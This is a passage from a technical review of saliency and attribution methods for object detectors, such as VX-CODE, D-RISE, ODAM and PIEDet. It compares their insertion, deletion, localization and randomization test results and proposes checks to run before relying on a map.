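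The shape of the hidden area also affects the result. A rider's bounding box usually contains much of the bicycle, so hiding it would remove evidence for both objects. Hiding only the area inside the rider's outline separates them better, although the rider's legs may still cover part of the bicycle's frame.

### MoXI: choosing regions that add something new

Computing every interaction is impractical for small patches. MoXI (Model eXplanation by Interactions), the method that Sumiyasu and colleagues developed for classifiers, takes interactions into account without listing them. It reveals one patch at a time, always choosing the patch b that gives the highest score together with the set S already visible. This is the same as choosing the patch with the highest value of:

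[v(b) − v(nothing)] + I(S, b)

Here I(S, b) is the interaction between the patch and the whole visible set, treated as one region.

Sumiyasu and colleagues illustrate the rule with a task in which the score is the sum of the distinct numbers present. With the numbers 2, 2 and 1, each 2 is worth 2 alone. Once one 2 is visible, the other has an interaction of −2 with it and adds nothing, so the rule picks the 1 next, for a total of 3. Choosing the two numbers with the highest separate values would give both 2s and a total of only 2.

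For ImageNet photographs that a small vision transformer had classified correctly, showing the model only the first 4% of patches selected by MoXI gave 90% accuracy. The same share of patches gave 25% when selected using Shapley values and 2% when selected using Grad-CAM. In a picture of a duck, MoXI selected some of the water as well as the bird. As with other search methods, the accuracy test favours MoXI because it measures nearly the same thing that the search optimizes.

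### How VX-CODE works

VX-CODE, introduced by Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2024) in *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels*, extends this approach to object detectors and lets the search choose several patches at once. Yamauchi and colleagues presented the method at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2026.

The target score, which they call the reward, is D-RISE's similarity score without the objectness factor, so it depends only on box overlap and class similarity. The search then runs as follows:

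1. Divide the image into square patches and black them all out. The grid is 8 by 8 if the detected box covers more than a fifth of the image, 24 by 24 if it covers at most 1%, and 16 by 16 otherwise.
2. Reveal each possible group of r hidden patches in turn, run the detector, and compute the reward.
3. Keep the group with the highest reward visible.
4. Repeat until every patch is visible.

A second version, patch deletion, starts from the full image and repeatedly deletes the group whose removal lowers the reward most. The two versions can give different maps for the same detection. For a surfboard, patch insertion selected the board and the sea around it, while patch deletion selected only the board.

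With r = 1, the choice follows MoXI's rule. For example, suppose the front wheel of a bicycle is already visible. The rear wheel might be worth 0.4 alone but have an interaction of −0.3 with the front wheel, so it adds 0.1. If the rider is worth 0.1 alone and has an interaction of +0.3 with the front wheel, the rider adds 0.4 and is chosen next.

A larger r helps when no single patch is a good starting point. In the earlier bicycle example, a search over single regions picked the rider first and missed the best pair, the two wheels. With r = 2, the search tries the wheels together and finds them immediately.

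Any greedy search that maximizes the score of the visible set, not just VX-CODE, accounts for interactions in this way, and Yamauchi and colleagues describe Visual Precision Search as essentially similar to patch insertion. VX-CODE adds the groups of patches, the separate deletion search and the game-theoretic analysis.

Its output is also one score per patch, so it does not show the interactions that guide the search. In the insertion map, the first patch gets a score of 1, and each later patch gets 1 minus the reward reached before it was added.

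The choice of reward can make a map highlight objects other than the one being explained. When Yamauchi and colleagues put nearly all the reward's weight on the class and almost none on the box's position, the map for one apple also highlighted the other apples, because their proposals matched the class just as well.

### Running time and restricted search

Trying groups of patches takes a lot of computation. A 16 by 16 grid has 256 patches and 32,640 pairs, and the search has to try the remaining pairs again at every step. To reduce this work, VX-CODE forms groups only from the 30 patches that give the highest reward when added alone, which leaves 435 pairs, and it goes back to trying single patches once it has ranked 10% of the image.

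Yamauchi and colleagues measured the effect of the shortcuts with r = 2 on 50 DETR detections, using an Nvidia RTX A6000 graphics card.

| Shortcuts | Insertion | Deletion | Seconds per detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.917 | 0.057 | 768 |
| Best 30 patches only | 0.917 | 0.059 | 288 |
| Groups for the first 10% only | 0.922 | 0.056 | 282 |
| Both | 0.921 | 0.058 | 96 |

The shortcuts barely worsen these scores. But the limit of 30 patches could exclude the kind of evidence that grouping patches is meant to reveal, because a patch that matters only in combination with another hidden patch has no effect when added alone.

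A third restriction matters more for scenes with several objects. When the detected box covers at most a fifth of the image, VX-CODE tries only patches whose centres lie in the box or within a margin around it. The margin is one seventh of the image's width or height, for example 100 pixels in an image 700 pixels wide. The map therefore cannot show the effect of a distant object on the detection.

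### A detector that needs a marker and an object

To test VX-CODE on a known dependence, Yamauchi and colleagues trained a biased DETR model. In about 70% of the training images, they placed a square marker just outside the upper right corner of each object's bounding box. The other images showed objects from the same seven classes without markers, and they treated those objects as background during training. The detector therefore had to use both the object and the marker to succeed.

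The detector's mean average precision was 83.4% on test images with markers and 34.7% on the original images, so it relied heavily on the marker. In the published examples, VX-CODE highlighted both the marker and the object, D-RISE and Grad-CAM++ mostly highlighted the marker, and SSGrad-CAM++ highlighted nearly the whole box.

The averages over the seven classes, with 50 detections in each, show how much the choice of test matters:

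| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| D-RISE | 0.69 | 0.015 |
| SSGrad-CAM++ | 0.80 | 0.045 |
| VX-CODE, r = 1 | 0.87 | 0.036 |

D-RISE had a better deletion score than VX-CODE in every class. If a detection needs both the marker and the object, removing either one destroys it, so a map that finds only the marker does very well on deletion. Insertion is more informative here because the score stays low until both are visible. The deletion result is still surprising, because D-RISE uses random masks while VX-CODE uses a search designed to lower the deletion score. The patches may have been too coarse to isolate the marker, or the greedy search may have selected poor patches.

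### Scores on ordinary detectors

On COCO photographs, VX-CODE had better scores than D-RISE, ODAM and SSGrad-CAM++. The figures are averages over 1,000 confident detections per detector.

| Method | DETR: insertion, deletion | Faster R-CNN: insertion, deletion |
|---|---|---|
| D-RISE | 0.839, 0.149 | 0.867, 0.152 |
| ODAM | 0.659, 0.150 | 0.854, 0.148 |
| SSGrad-CAM++ | 0.871, 0.114 | 0.900, 0.126 |
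| VX-CODE, r = 1 | 0.904, 0.053 | 0.912, 0.072 |
| VX-CODE, r = 3 | 0.909, 0.052 | 0.922, 0.067 |

Choosing three patches at a time (r = 3) instead of one improved VX-CODE's results only slightly, so most of its advantage over other methods comes from greedy search. On the PASCAL VOC dataset with Faster R-CNN, SSGrad-CAM++ had a better insertion score than VX-CODE with r = 3 (0.890 against 0.850).

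Visual Precision Search, which is also greedy, is a closer competing method. Yamauchi and colleagues compared it with VX-CODE at r = 1, using 500 detections for each of the first two detectors and 100 for Grounding DINO.

| Detector | Visual Precision Search: insertion, deletion | VX-CODE: insertion, deletion |
|---|---|---|
| DETR | 0.908, 0.088 | 0.900, 0.058 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.901, 0.120 | 0.912, 0.070 |
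| Grounding DINO | 0.946, 0.300 | 0.962, 0.211 |

VX-CODE and Visual Precision Search have similar insertion scores, but VX-CODE scores clearly better on deletion. That advantage may come largely from VX-CODE using a separate ranking for each test, while Visual Precision Search uses a single ranking that must work well for both.

The supplement to *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* also measures interactions directly. It takes the top five patches from each method's map and averages the interaction over all pairs, using 300 DETR detections. The average was 0.051 for VX-CODE, 0.031 for D-RISE, 0.025 for SSGrad-CAM++ and 0.020 for ODAM. VX-CODE chooses patches that work better together, but 0.051 is small for a reward that can reach 1. The measurement also leaves the rest of the image blank, so it is weak evidence of how the patches interact in the complete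 scene.

### Explaining a detector's mistakes

Surroundings can mislead a detector as well as help it. In one photograph, DETR labelled a dog as a bird. VX-CODE selected the dog's body and the sky, and Yamauchi and colleagues suggest that the detector had learned to associate sky with birds because many training photographs of birds include sky. In another photograph, the detector misplaced the bounding box of a bicycle with a rider. VX-CODE selected the rider's face and legs, possibly because most bicycles in the training data had riders.

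The quantitative results cover 200 wrong labels and 200 misplaced boxes. They measure how well each map accounts for the wrong prediction.

| Method | Wrong label: insertion, deletion | Misplaced box: insertion, deletion |
|---|---|---|
| D-RISE | 0.627, 0.256 | 0.759, 0.133 |
| ODAM | 0.413, 0.243 | 0.553, 0.198 |
| SSGrad-CAM++ | 0.647, 0.220 | 0.766, 0.120 |
| VX-CODE, r = 3 | 0.738, 0.168 | 0.787, 0.078 |

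VX-CODE's lead on insertion is larger for wrong labels than for misplaced boxes. However, a high insertion score means only that the selected patches reproduce the mistake. To find out whether the sky caused the wrong label, someone would have to replace the sky with another background and see whether "bird" changed to "dog".

### Removing whole objects

Removing an object from a photograph is a more direct way to test what it contributes. In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) cut objects out along known outlines and used an inpainting network to fill the gaps with plausible background. The result looks more natural than a black patch, but the network fills large gaps poorly, so they removed only objects that covered less than 30% of the image.

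They first tested a multi-label classifier on COCO. If the classifier recognizes keyboards by their own appearance, a picture with a keyboard but no monitor should get a higher "keyboard" score than one with a monitor but no keyboard. In one photograph, the "keyboard" score was 1.99 with only the keyboard and 4.67 with only the monitors. In 34% of cases across all classes, the score for an object was higher after removing that object than after removing the most helpful other object. For computer mice, the figure was over 90%, although the classifier had an average precision of 0.88 for that class. Ordinary accuracy did not reveal the problem because mice nearly always appear with the usual equipment around them.

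Shetty and colleagues then tabulated, for each pair of classes, the share of images in which removing one class changes a segmentation model's IoU for the other by more than a set threshold. Removing cars affected the road in 21% of images and the sidewalk in 22%. In one example, after the car was removed, the model predicted a sidewalk where there was none.

Shetty and colleagues argue that traces left by the inpainting did not cause such errors, because most removals had little effect and the large effects were limited to particular pairs of classes. Unedited photographs also support their conclusion, since the model's IoU for sidewalks was 0.67 in street scenes with cars and 0.40 in scenes without them. Scenes without cars may be harder for other reasons, but training on images with objects removed raised the IoU in those scenes to 0.46 and left it almost unchanged, at 0.65, in scenes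 with cars.

This is the published table most similar to the one for the bicycle and its rider. However, it averages over many images and counts improvements and deteriorations alike. It shows that cars affect the results for sidewalks, but not whether a particular car improved or worsened them.

Familiar surroundings do not always help a detector. *ContextShift* (2026) placed objects in scenes where they were more or less likely to occur. Detection was best at intermediate compatibility and worse at both extremes. The benchmark's measure of how readily detectors form candidate boxes fell by 22.5% in the least compatible scenes and by 9.9% in the most compatible ones. The proposed explanation for the drop in the most compatible scenes is that detectors learn a narrow range of lighting, scale and position for familiar scenes, and an inserted object may fall outside it. Counts of how often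 two things appear together are therefore not enough to tell whether one will help or hinder detection of the other.

### Tracing context through the network

To identify what a detector recognized outside an object's box, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, use L-CRP, which treats each channel of a layer as a concept. Their method works in three steps:

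1. Pass the class score of one detection back through the network with layer-wise relevance propagation, and add up the relevance that reaches each channel.
2. Repeat the backward pass through a single channel to get a map of where that concept occurs in the image.
3. Find the training images in which the channel was most relevant, so that a person can give it a name, such as "dog" or "splashing water".

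For each concept, Dreyer and colleagues also compute a context score, the average share of positive attribution that falls outside the object's box. To check this score, they altered the background in eight ways and measured how much the concept's relevance changed. The correlation between the score and this change was 0.80 for the detector YOLOv5 and 0.71 for YOLOv6. Scores based on activation instead of relevance overestimated context. For example, a channel for giraffe skin was active on every giraffe in the picture, including those that had no bearing on the detection being explained.

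In one photograph, the most relevant concepts for detecting a frisbee included features of dogs. When Dreyer and colleagues removed the dog by inpainting, YOLOv6 no longer detected the frisbee. They also switched off the network's dog channels, which lowered the frisbee logit by about 6% in images with a dog and had no significant effect in images without one. This is good evidence that the model's detection of frisbees depends partly on dogs, because two different interventions produced consistent results and neither relies on how the map looks.

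They also found that switching off person concepts harmed surfboard detections more than switching off surfboard concepts harmed person detections. This is probably because 97% of the training images with a surfboard also contained a person, while only 5% of those with a person contained a surfboard. Bicycles and their riders may show the same asymmetry.

Concept names are human interpretations, and a channel may respond to several things. One YOLOv6 channel was relevant to blankets on beds, birds' feathers and the water around boats, so Dreyer and colleagues measured its context score separately for each class. L-CRP also starts from the class score, so it does not explain how the surroundings affect the position of a bounding box's edges.

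### Equally accurate models can disagree

Retraining a model may change its table of effects, as it may change any faithful map. In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) measured how much explanations from similarly accurate models disagree in driving scenes. Their models predicted a car's action, such as steering left or stopping, from a description of the relative positions and motion of objects in the scene.

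They trained 100 models made of decision trees, all within about 2% of one another in performance, and selected 32 of 116 graph neural networks that came within 5% of the best. For each scene, they used SHAP to rank about 40 features by importance and measured the models' agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no agreement.

| Models | All predictions | Correct predictions |
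|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Graph neural networks | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Agreement was low even when the models were right. It was higher for the few most important features, so much of the disagreement was about lower-ranked features. Some of the disagreement may also come from errors in the SHAP estimates.

These models received symbolic descriptions rather than pixels and did no object detection, so the figures don't apply to detectors. They do suggest training a detector several times, making a table of effects for each version, and checking which entries stay the same. If the rider helps the detector find the bicycle in every version, the effect probably comes from the training data rather than from one network.

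### No agreed target for a whole scene

All the detector methods described so far explain one prediction at a time. Explaining a scene with a single map requires combining the detections into one number, and there is no agreed way to do this. The next table applies four possible targets to the bicycle and its rider.

| Target | Bicycle's Shapley value | Person's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two scores | 0.60 | 1.10 |
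| Product of the two scores | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Lower of the two scores | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Number of detections scoring above 0.6 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

The person gets three times as much credit as the bicycle under the last target but only about 1.3 times as much under the product. The product and the lower score suit tasks where every object must be found, while the count changes only when a score crosses the threshold. None of the targets shows that the bicycle lowers the person's score.

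The full table avoids having to choose a single target, but it is still a proposal. Shetty and colleagues tested effects between classes in segmentation, and Dreyer and colleagues tested a few pairs of classes in detectors. Neither study provides a signed table of every object's effect on every detection in one photograph, checked against the results of removing the objects. No tested method yet separates effects that pass through the network's features from those that arise when non-maximum suppression deletes a neighbour's box. It is also unknown how often three-way effects are large enough to make a table of pairs misleading.

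## Choosing and testing a method for scenes with several objects

No method is best for every question about a scene, and published rankings can reverse when the detector changes. It makes sense to choose a method based first on the question, then on the model access and time available, and to test it on the detector in use.

### From the question to the method

The question determines the target score, which narrows the choice of method.

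| Question | Target score | With access to the network | With outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why this class? | Class score of the detection | ODAM's class map | BSED |
| Why this box? | A box coordinate, or IoU with the original box | ODAM's coordinate maps | D-RISE or VX-CODE, using IoU alone |
| Which object did the detector find? | Confidence of the detection | ODAM, or difference maps if objects overlap | D-RISE |
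| Which parts are enough for the detection? | Box overlap combined with class score or similarity | Same as with outputs only | VX-CODE or Visual Precision Search |
| What context mattered? | Class score | L-CRP | Removing one object at a time |
| Why did the detector miss this object? | Similarity to the correct box and label | Same as with outputs only | D-RISE or Visual Precision Search |

The methods in the last column need different amounts of output from the detector. D-RISE compares full lists of class probabilities, so it doesn't work as designed on a web service that returns only one label and one confidence score per box. SODEx can use this output. Explaining a missed object also requires the service to return detections with very low confidence.

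Time matters most when there are many detections to explain. Making 10,000 maps takes an hour and a half at 0.54 seconds per map, but more than eight days at 71 seconds. One solution is to use a gradient method for all the detections and a masking method for a small sample that includes errors and crowded scenes. Sharing masked runs between detections reduces D-RISE's computing time per object in busy images.

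### What ODExAI measured

*ODExAI* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Cao, 2025) proposes a common set of tests for explanations of detectors. The tests cover faithfulness (insertion and deletion), localization (the two pointing games) and complexity. Complexity includes running time and sparsity, which is a map's highest value divided by its average value.

They tried the tests on three methods, two detectors (YOLOX and Faster R-CNN) and two datasets (COCO and PASCAL VOC), using 2,000 masks for each masking method. These are the results for Faster R-CNN on COCO:

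| Measure | D-CLOSE | G-CAME | D-RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.912 | 0.718 | 0.867 |
| Deletion | 0.049 | 0.169 | 0.152 |
| Insertion minus deletion | 0.863 | 0.549 | 0.715 |
| Pointing game | 88.49% | 96.13% | 84.12% |
| Share of the map inside the box | 36.13% | 70.11% | 20.74% |
| Seconds per map | 71.42 | 0.54 | 99.11 |

In all four combinations of detector and dataset, D-CLOSE had the best insertion-minus-deletion score and G-CAME had the best localization. D-CLOSE's lead was sometimes tiny, as with YOLOX on PASCAL VOC, where it scored 0.676 and D-RISE scored 0.672.

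Some of these figures may not be new measurements. In their paper on VX-CODE, Yamauchi and colleagues report the same insertion and deletion scores for D-RISE on Faster R-CNN, to three decimal places on both datasets, even though they used 5,000 masks instead of 2,000. The two papers therefore shouldn't count as independent evidence about D-RISE.

The sparsity results are also puzzling. G-CAME darkens everything far from the object, so its maps should be concentrated, but its sparsity with YOLOX on COCO was only 2.84, which means the average pixel value was about 35% of the highest.

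Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few methods and that their measures have different scales. They suggest comparing each method with a deliberately bad explanation, which would show how much of the method's score even a bad explanation can get.

### Why localization and faithfulness can disagree

Localization tests reward a map for staying inside the object's box, but a detector can use evidence outside it, such as the tap above a sink. In this invented example, the detection of a sink gets these scores:

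| Visible regions | Score |
|---|---|
| Front of the basin | 0.40 |
| Back of the basin, or tap, alone | 0 |
| Front and back | 0.50 |
| Front and tap | 0.80 |
| Back and tap | 0.30 |
| All three | 0.90 |

Now compare two maps, each of which gives its top region 3 points, the next 2 and the last 1.

| Order of regions | Share of the map inside the box | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front, back, tap | 83% | 0.45 | 0.25 |
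| Front, tap, back | 67% | 0.55 | 0.25 |

The map that ranks the tap second has the better insertion score but the worse localization score. Both maps get the same result in the ordinary pointing game, because both have their highest value inside the box.

The two versions of VX-CODE differ in a similar way on a real detector. Yamauchi and colleagues found that, for DETR on COCO, 64% of the patch-deletion map fell inside the object's box, compared with 52% of the patch-insertion map. The insertion search can select helpful surroundings, while the deletion search mostly selects the object itself.

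Localization is therefore a suitable test when a map is meant to show which object the detector found. But a method whose maps always stay inside the box can't show whether the detector also used evidence from the context.

### Rankings that reverse

The method that does best on one detector may not do best on another. Zhao and Chan found that ODAM beat D-RISE on both insertion and deletion on the FCOS detector. The rest of the table comes from tests by Yamauchi and colleagues, in which the best method varied.

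| Detector, dataset and score tested | ODAM: insertion, deletion | D-RISE: insertion, deletion |
|---|---|---|
| FCOS, COCO, confidence | 0.503, 0.727 | 0.434, 0.734 |
| DETR, COCO, box and class | 0.659, 0.150 | 0.839, 0.149 |
| DETR, PASCAL VOC, box and class | 0.581, 0.199 | 0.704, 0.181 |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO, box and class | 0.854, 0.148 | 0.867, 0.152 |
| Faster R-CNN, PASCAL VOC, box and class | 0.849, 0.144 | 0.783, 0.206 |
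| DETR, COCO, box only | 0.885, 0.383 | 0.881, 0.397 |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO, class only | 0.866, 0.077 | 0.864, 0.089 |

On DETR with COCO, ODAM's insertion-minus-deletion score was 0.509, well below D-RISE's 0.690. The two methods' ranking in the pointing game also reversed. On FCOS, the brightest pixel fell inside the object's box for 91.9% of ODAM's maps and 82.6% of D-RISE's, compared with 60.2% and 88.9% on DETR.

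The target score probably explains part of the reversal. D-RISE builds its maps from the combination of box overlap and class similarity that Yamauchi and colleagues used in their main test. Zhao and Chan computed ODAM's maps from the detection's confidence and then tracked that confidence in their test. Each test favours the method whose maps were built from the score it measures. When Yamauchi and colleagues tested only the box and made ODAM's maps from the box coordinates, ODAM moved slightly ahead on DETR.

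Something besides the target must contribute to the difference, because ODAM clearly won on Faster R-CNN with PASCAL VOC even though the test used D-RISE's own score. The detector and the layer may also matter. The tests of FCOS and Faster R-CNN used a feature pyramid, a set of feature maps at several resolutions that feeds the final predictions. DETR has no such pyramid, so Zhao and Chan explained it using the last stage of its convolutional backbone. The gradient then has to pass through all of DETR's attention layers, and a local gradient may describe such a long calculation poorly. Because the detector and the layer changed together, it is unclear from these results how much each contributed.

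There is less evidence that the baseline caused the reversal. Zhao and Chan replaced deleted pixels with random values, while Yamauchi and colleagues blacked out patches in VX-CODE. Switching from black to blur barely changed VX-CODE's scores, but that comparison did not include ODAM or D-RISE.

Finding the cause would require changing one of these factors at a time. For models that inspect industrial products, *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) addresses the related question of whether a method is more faithful when its structure is closer to how the model makes its decision.

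Even a perfectly controlled experiment might not identify a single best method. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that "faithfulness" leaves important choices open, so two reasonable tests can measure different things. Users should therefore compare methods on their own detector, using the score they want to explain.

### Randomization tests on detectors

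*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) applied the weight-randomization test to Faster R-CNN and two one-stage detectors, SSD and EfficientDet-D0. The study used Guided Backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, on 15 COCO images.

They randomized the weights in stages, starting with the last layers, and inspected the maps for six features. For example, a map lost a point if it traced edges after randomization and gained one if its texture had changed. The highest possible score was 7.

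| Detector | Guided Backpropagation, with or without SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients, with or without SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

The detector affected the scores more than the method did. On Faster R-CNN, Guided Backpropagation produced a checkerboard pattern that remained after randomization. Guided Backpropagation did better on EfficientDet-D0, possibly because that detector has no ReLU steps, which makes the method work like plain gradients.

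The paper is inconsistent about which maps passed. According to the results section, all the methods passed because every map changed, but according to the conclusion, only EfficientDet-D0 passed both the weight test and a test with random labels. Yet Padmanabhan and colleagues ran the label test only on SSD, using sonar images of marine debris, and none of the methods failed it. The study is therefore good evidence that results depend on the detector, but it doesn't reliably show which detectors are safe.

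Later tests on transformer detectors were more encouraging. When DETR's weights were randomized, VX-CODE's patch rankings had almost no correlation with the original rankings (−0.03 for patch insertion and −0.01 for patch deletion, averaged over 100 detections). However, structural similarity, which compares the appearance of two maps, was 0.31 for patch deletion.

Beemelmanns and colleagues tested attribution maps for a 3D driving detector by randomizing its weights. When they randomized the whole network, the maps became meaningless. When they randomized only the transformer decoder and kept the backbone's trained weights, the maps were noisy but still highlighted some relevant objects. They concluded that the maps are sensitive to the decoder. The result also suggests that a trained backbone can make a map look sensible even when the part that produces the detections has learned nothing.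 This is a reason to randomize the decoder or detection head separately before randomizing the whole network.

### Signs of a bad map

**Neighbouring objects have nearly identical maps.** The method may be explaining the class instead of the individual object, as Grad-CAM often does, or the two objects may share evidence. For example, a rider's legs can help the detector find both the rider and the horse. Covering the highlighted part of the neighbour and running the detector again helps distinguish these cases. If the target's score and box barely change, the highlight on the neighbour is suspect. The same result could occur if the detector has redundant evidence elsewhere, so it helps to repeat the test with other parts of the image covered.

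**A map that merely fills or traces the box** can still score well. In the planted-marker test by Yamauchi and colleagues, SSGrad-CAM++ highlighted everything for one bottle, yet its average insertion score for bottles was 0.902, almost the same as VX-CODE's 0.904. A plain filled box, run through the same tests as if it were a map, is a useful control. If the real map does no better, there is little reason to trust its details inside the box.

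**The map changes with the random seed.** Zhao and Chan attribute the speckle in D-RISE's maps to its random masks. A rough calculation shows how many masks are needed. Suppose each region is visible in half of N masks, and the scores of the masked images have a standard deviation of 0.2. The measured difference between a region's average score when visible and when hidden has a standard error of about:

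2 × 0.2 / √N

The noise is 0.018 with 500 masks and 0.006 with 5,000, so with 500 masks a region with a true effect of 0.02 is hard to distinguish from noise. Halving the noise takes four times as many masks. A simple check is to make the map twice with different seeds and compare the top-ranked regions. These should match for ODAM and G-CAME, which use no random masks.

### Tests to run before relying on a map

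The following tests are a reasonable minimum for a detector in regular use:

1. Choose about 50 detections, including mistakes, small objects and objects of the same class that stand close together.
2. Make the maps with two methods that work differently, such as ODAM and D-RISE, using the same target score as far as possible.
3. Check for the three signs of a bad map, and randomize the detection head and then the whole network.
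4. Cover the highest-ranked region and, separately, a low-ranked region of the same size. The first change should affect the target score more.
5. Repeat the covering test with a different baseline, such as blur instead of black.
6. For any important conclusion, make a realistic edit. If a map suggests that a detector needs the tap to find a sink, remove the tap with inpainting and run the detector again.

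If none of 50 randomly chosen detections fails a test, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 6%. This applies only to images like those in the sample. A sample that deliberately includes many difficult cases is better for finding faults than for estimating how common they are.

When mistakes would be serious, training a copy of the detector on images with a planted marker is also worthwhile. The marker should lie outside the object's bounding box, because a method that just highlights the whole object would also highlight a marker inside the box.

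### Detectors built to explain themselves

Another option is to build the explanation into the detector. Xiang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *PIEDet*, modify a one-stage detector so that it classifies each location by comparing its features with a learned prototype for every class. A prototype is a list of numbers that represents the typical features of a class. The response for class k is:

S_k = σ(z · p_k + b_k)

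Here z contains the features at one location, p_k is the prototype scaled to length 1, b_k is a constant for the class, and σ is the sigmoid function. Suppose z is (2, 1), the dog prototype is (0.8, 0.6) and the constant is −1. The dot product is 2.2, so the dog response is σ(1.2) = 0.77. If the cat prototype is (0.6, −0.8) with the same constant, the cat response is σ(−0.6) = 0.35.

PIEDet has separate prototypes for feature maps at three resolutions. It enlarges the responses for a class to the size of the image, averages them and displays the result as a map. The detector has already computed these responses to classify the objects, so the map requires no gradients, masks or baseline.

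This design didn't reduce accuracy in the published tests. On ExDark, a set of low-light photographs, PIEDet had a mean average precision of 69.1%, compared with 64.4% for the standard YOLOv8 detector. It was also more accurate on two sets of hazy images and on ordinary PASCAL VOC photographs, and it ran slightly faster.

The explanations were less clearly better than those of post-hoc methods. The table gives the insertion and deletion scores for class confidence:

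| Dataset | PIEDet: insertion, deletion | ODAM: insertion, deletion | D-RISE: insertion, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExDark, low light | 0.162, 0.379 | 0.191, 0.357 | 0.070, 0.394 |
| RTTS, real haze | 0.101, 0.279 | 0.090, 0.271 | 0.066, 0.278 |
| VOC2012-FOG, artificial haze | 0.307, 0.406 | 0.300, 0.384 | 0.267, 0.423 |

ODAM had the best deletion score on all three datasets, while PIEDet had the best insertion score on the two hazy ones. PIEDet's main advantage was efficiency. On ExDark, it took 36% less time than ODAM and used about 1 GB of memory instead of 9 GB.

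PIEDet's main drawback for scenes with several objects is that it makes one map per class. If an image contains two dogs, both share a map, which cannot show what the detector used to find each one. Xiang and colleagues designed their insertion and deletion tests around these class maps and averaged the results over all the qualifying objects of a class. The map also explains only the classification, not the position of the box.

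PIEDet also requires users to train a new detector with labelled boxes, so it cannot explain an existing one. Part of its training rewards prototype responses inside the correct boxes, which makes good localization likely by design. The warning in the title of *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) applies here.

Finally, PIEDet's calculation is transparent only from the features z onwards. A deep network produces those features, and the features at each location depend on a wide area of the image. If water around a boat strengthens the features at the boat's centre, the map will highlight the boat and leave the water dark. PIEDet therefore needs the same tests with edited images as post-hoc methods.
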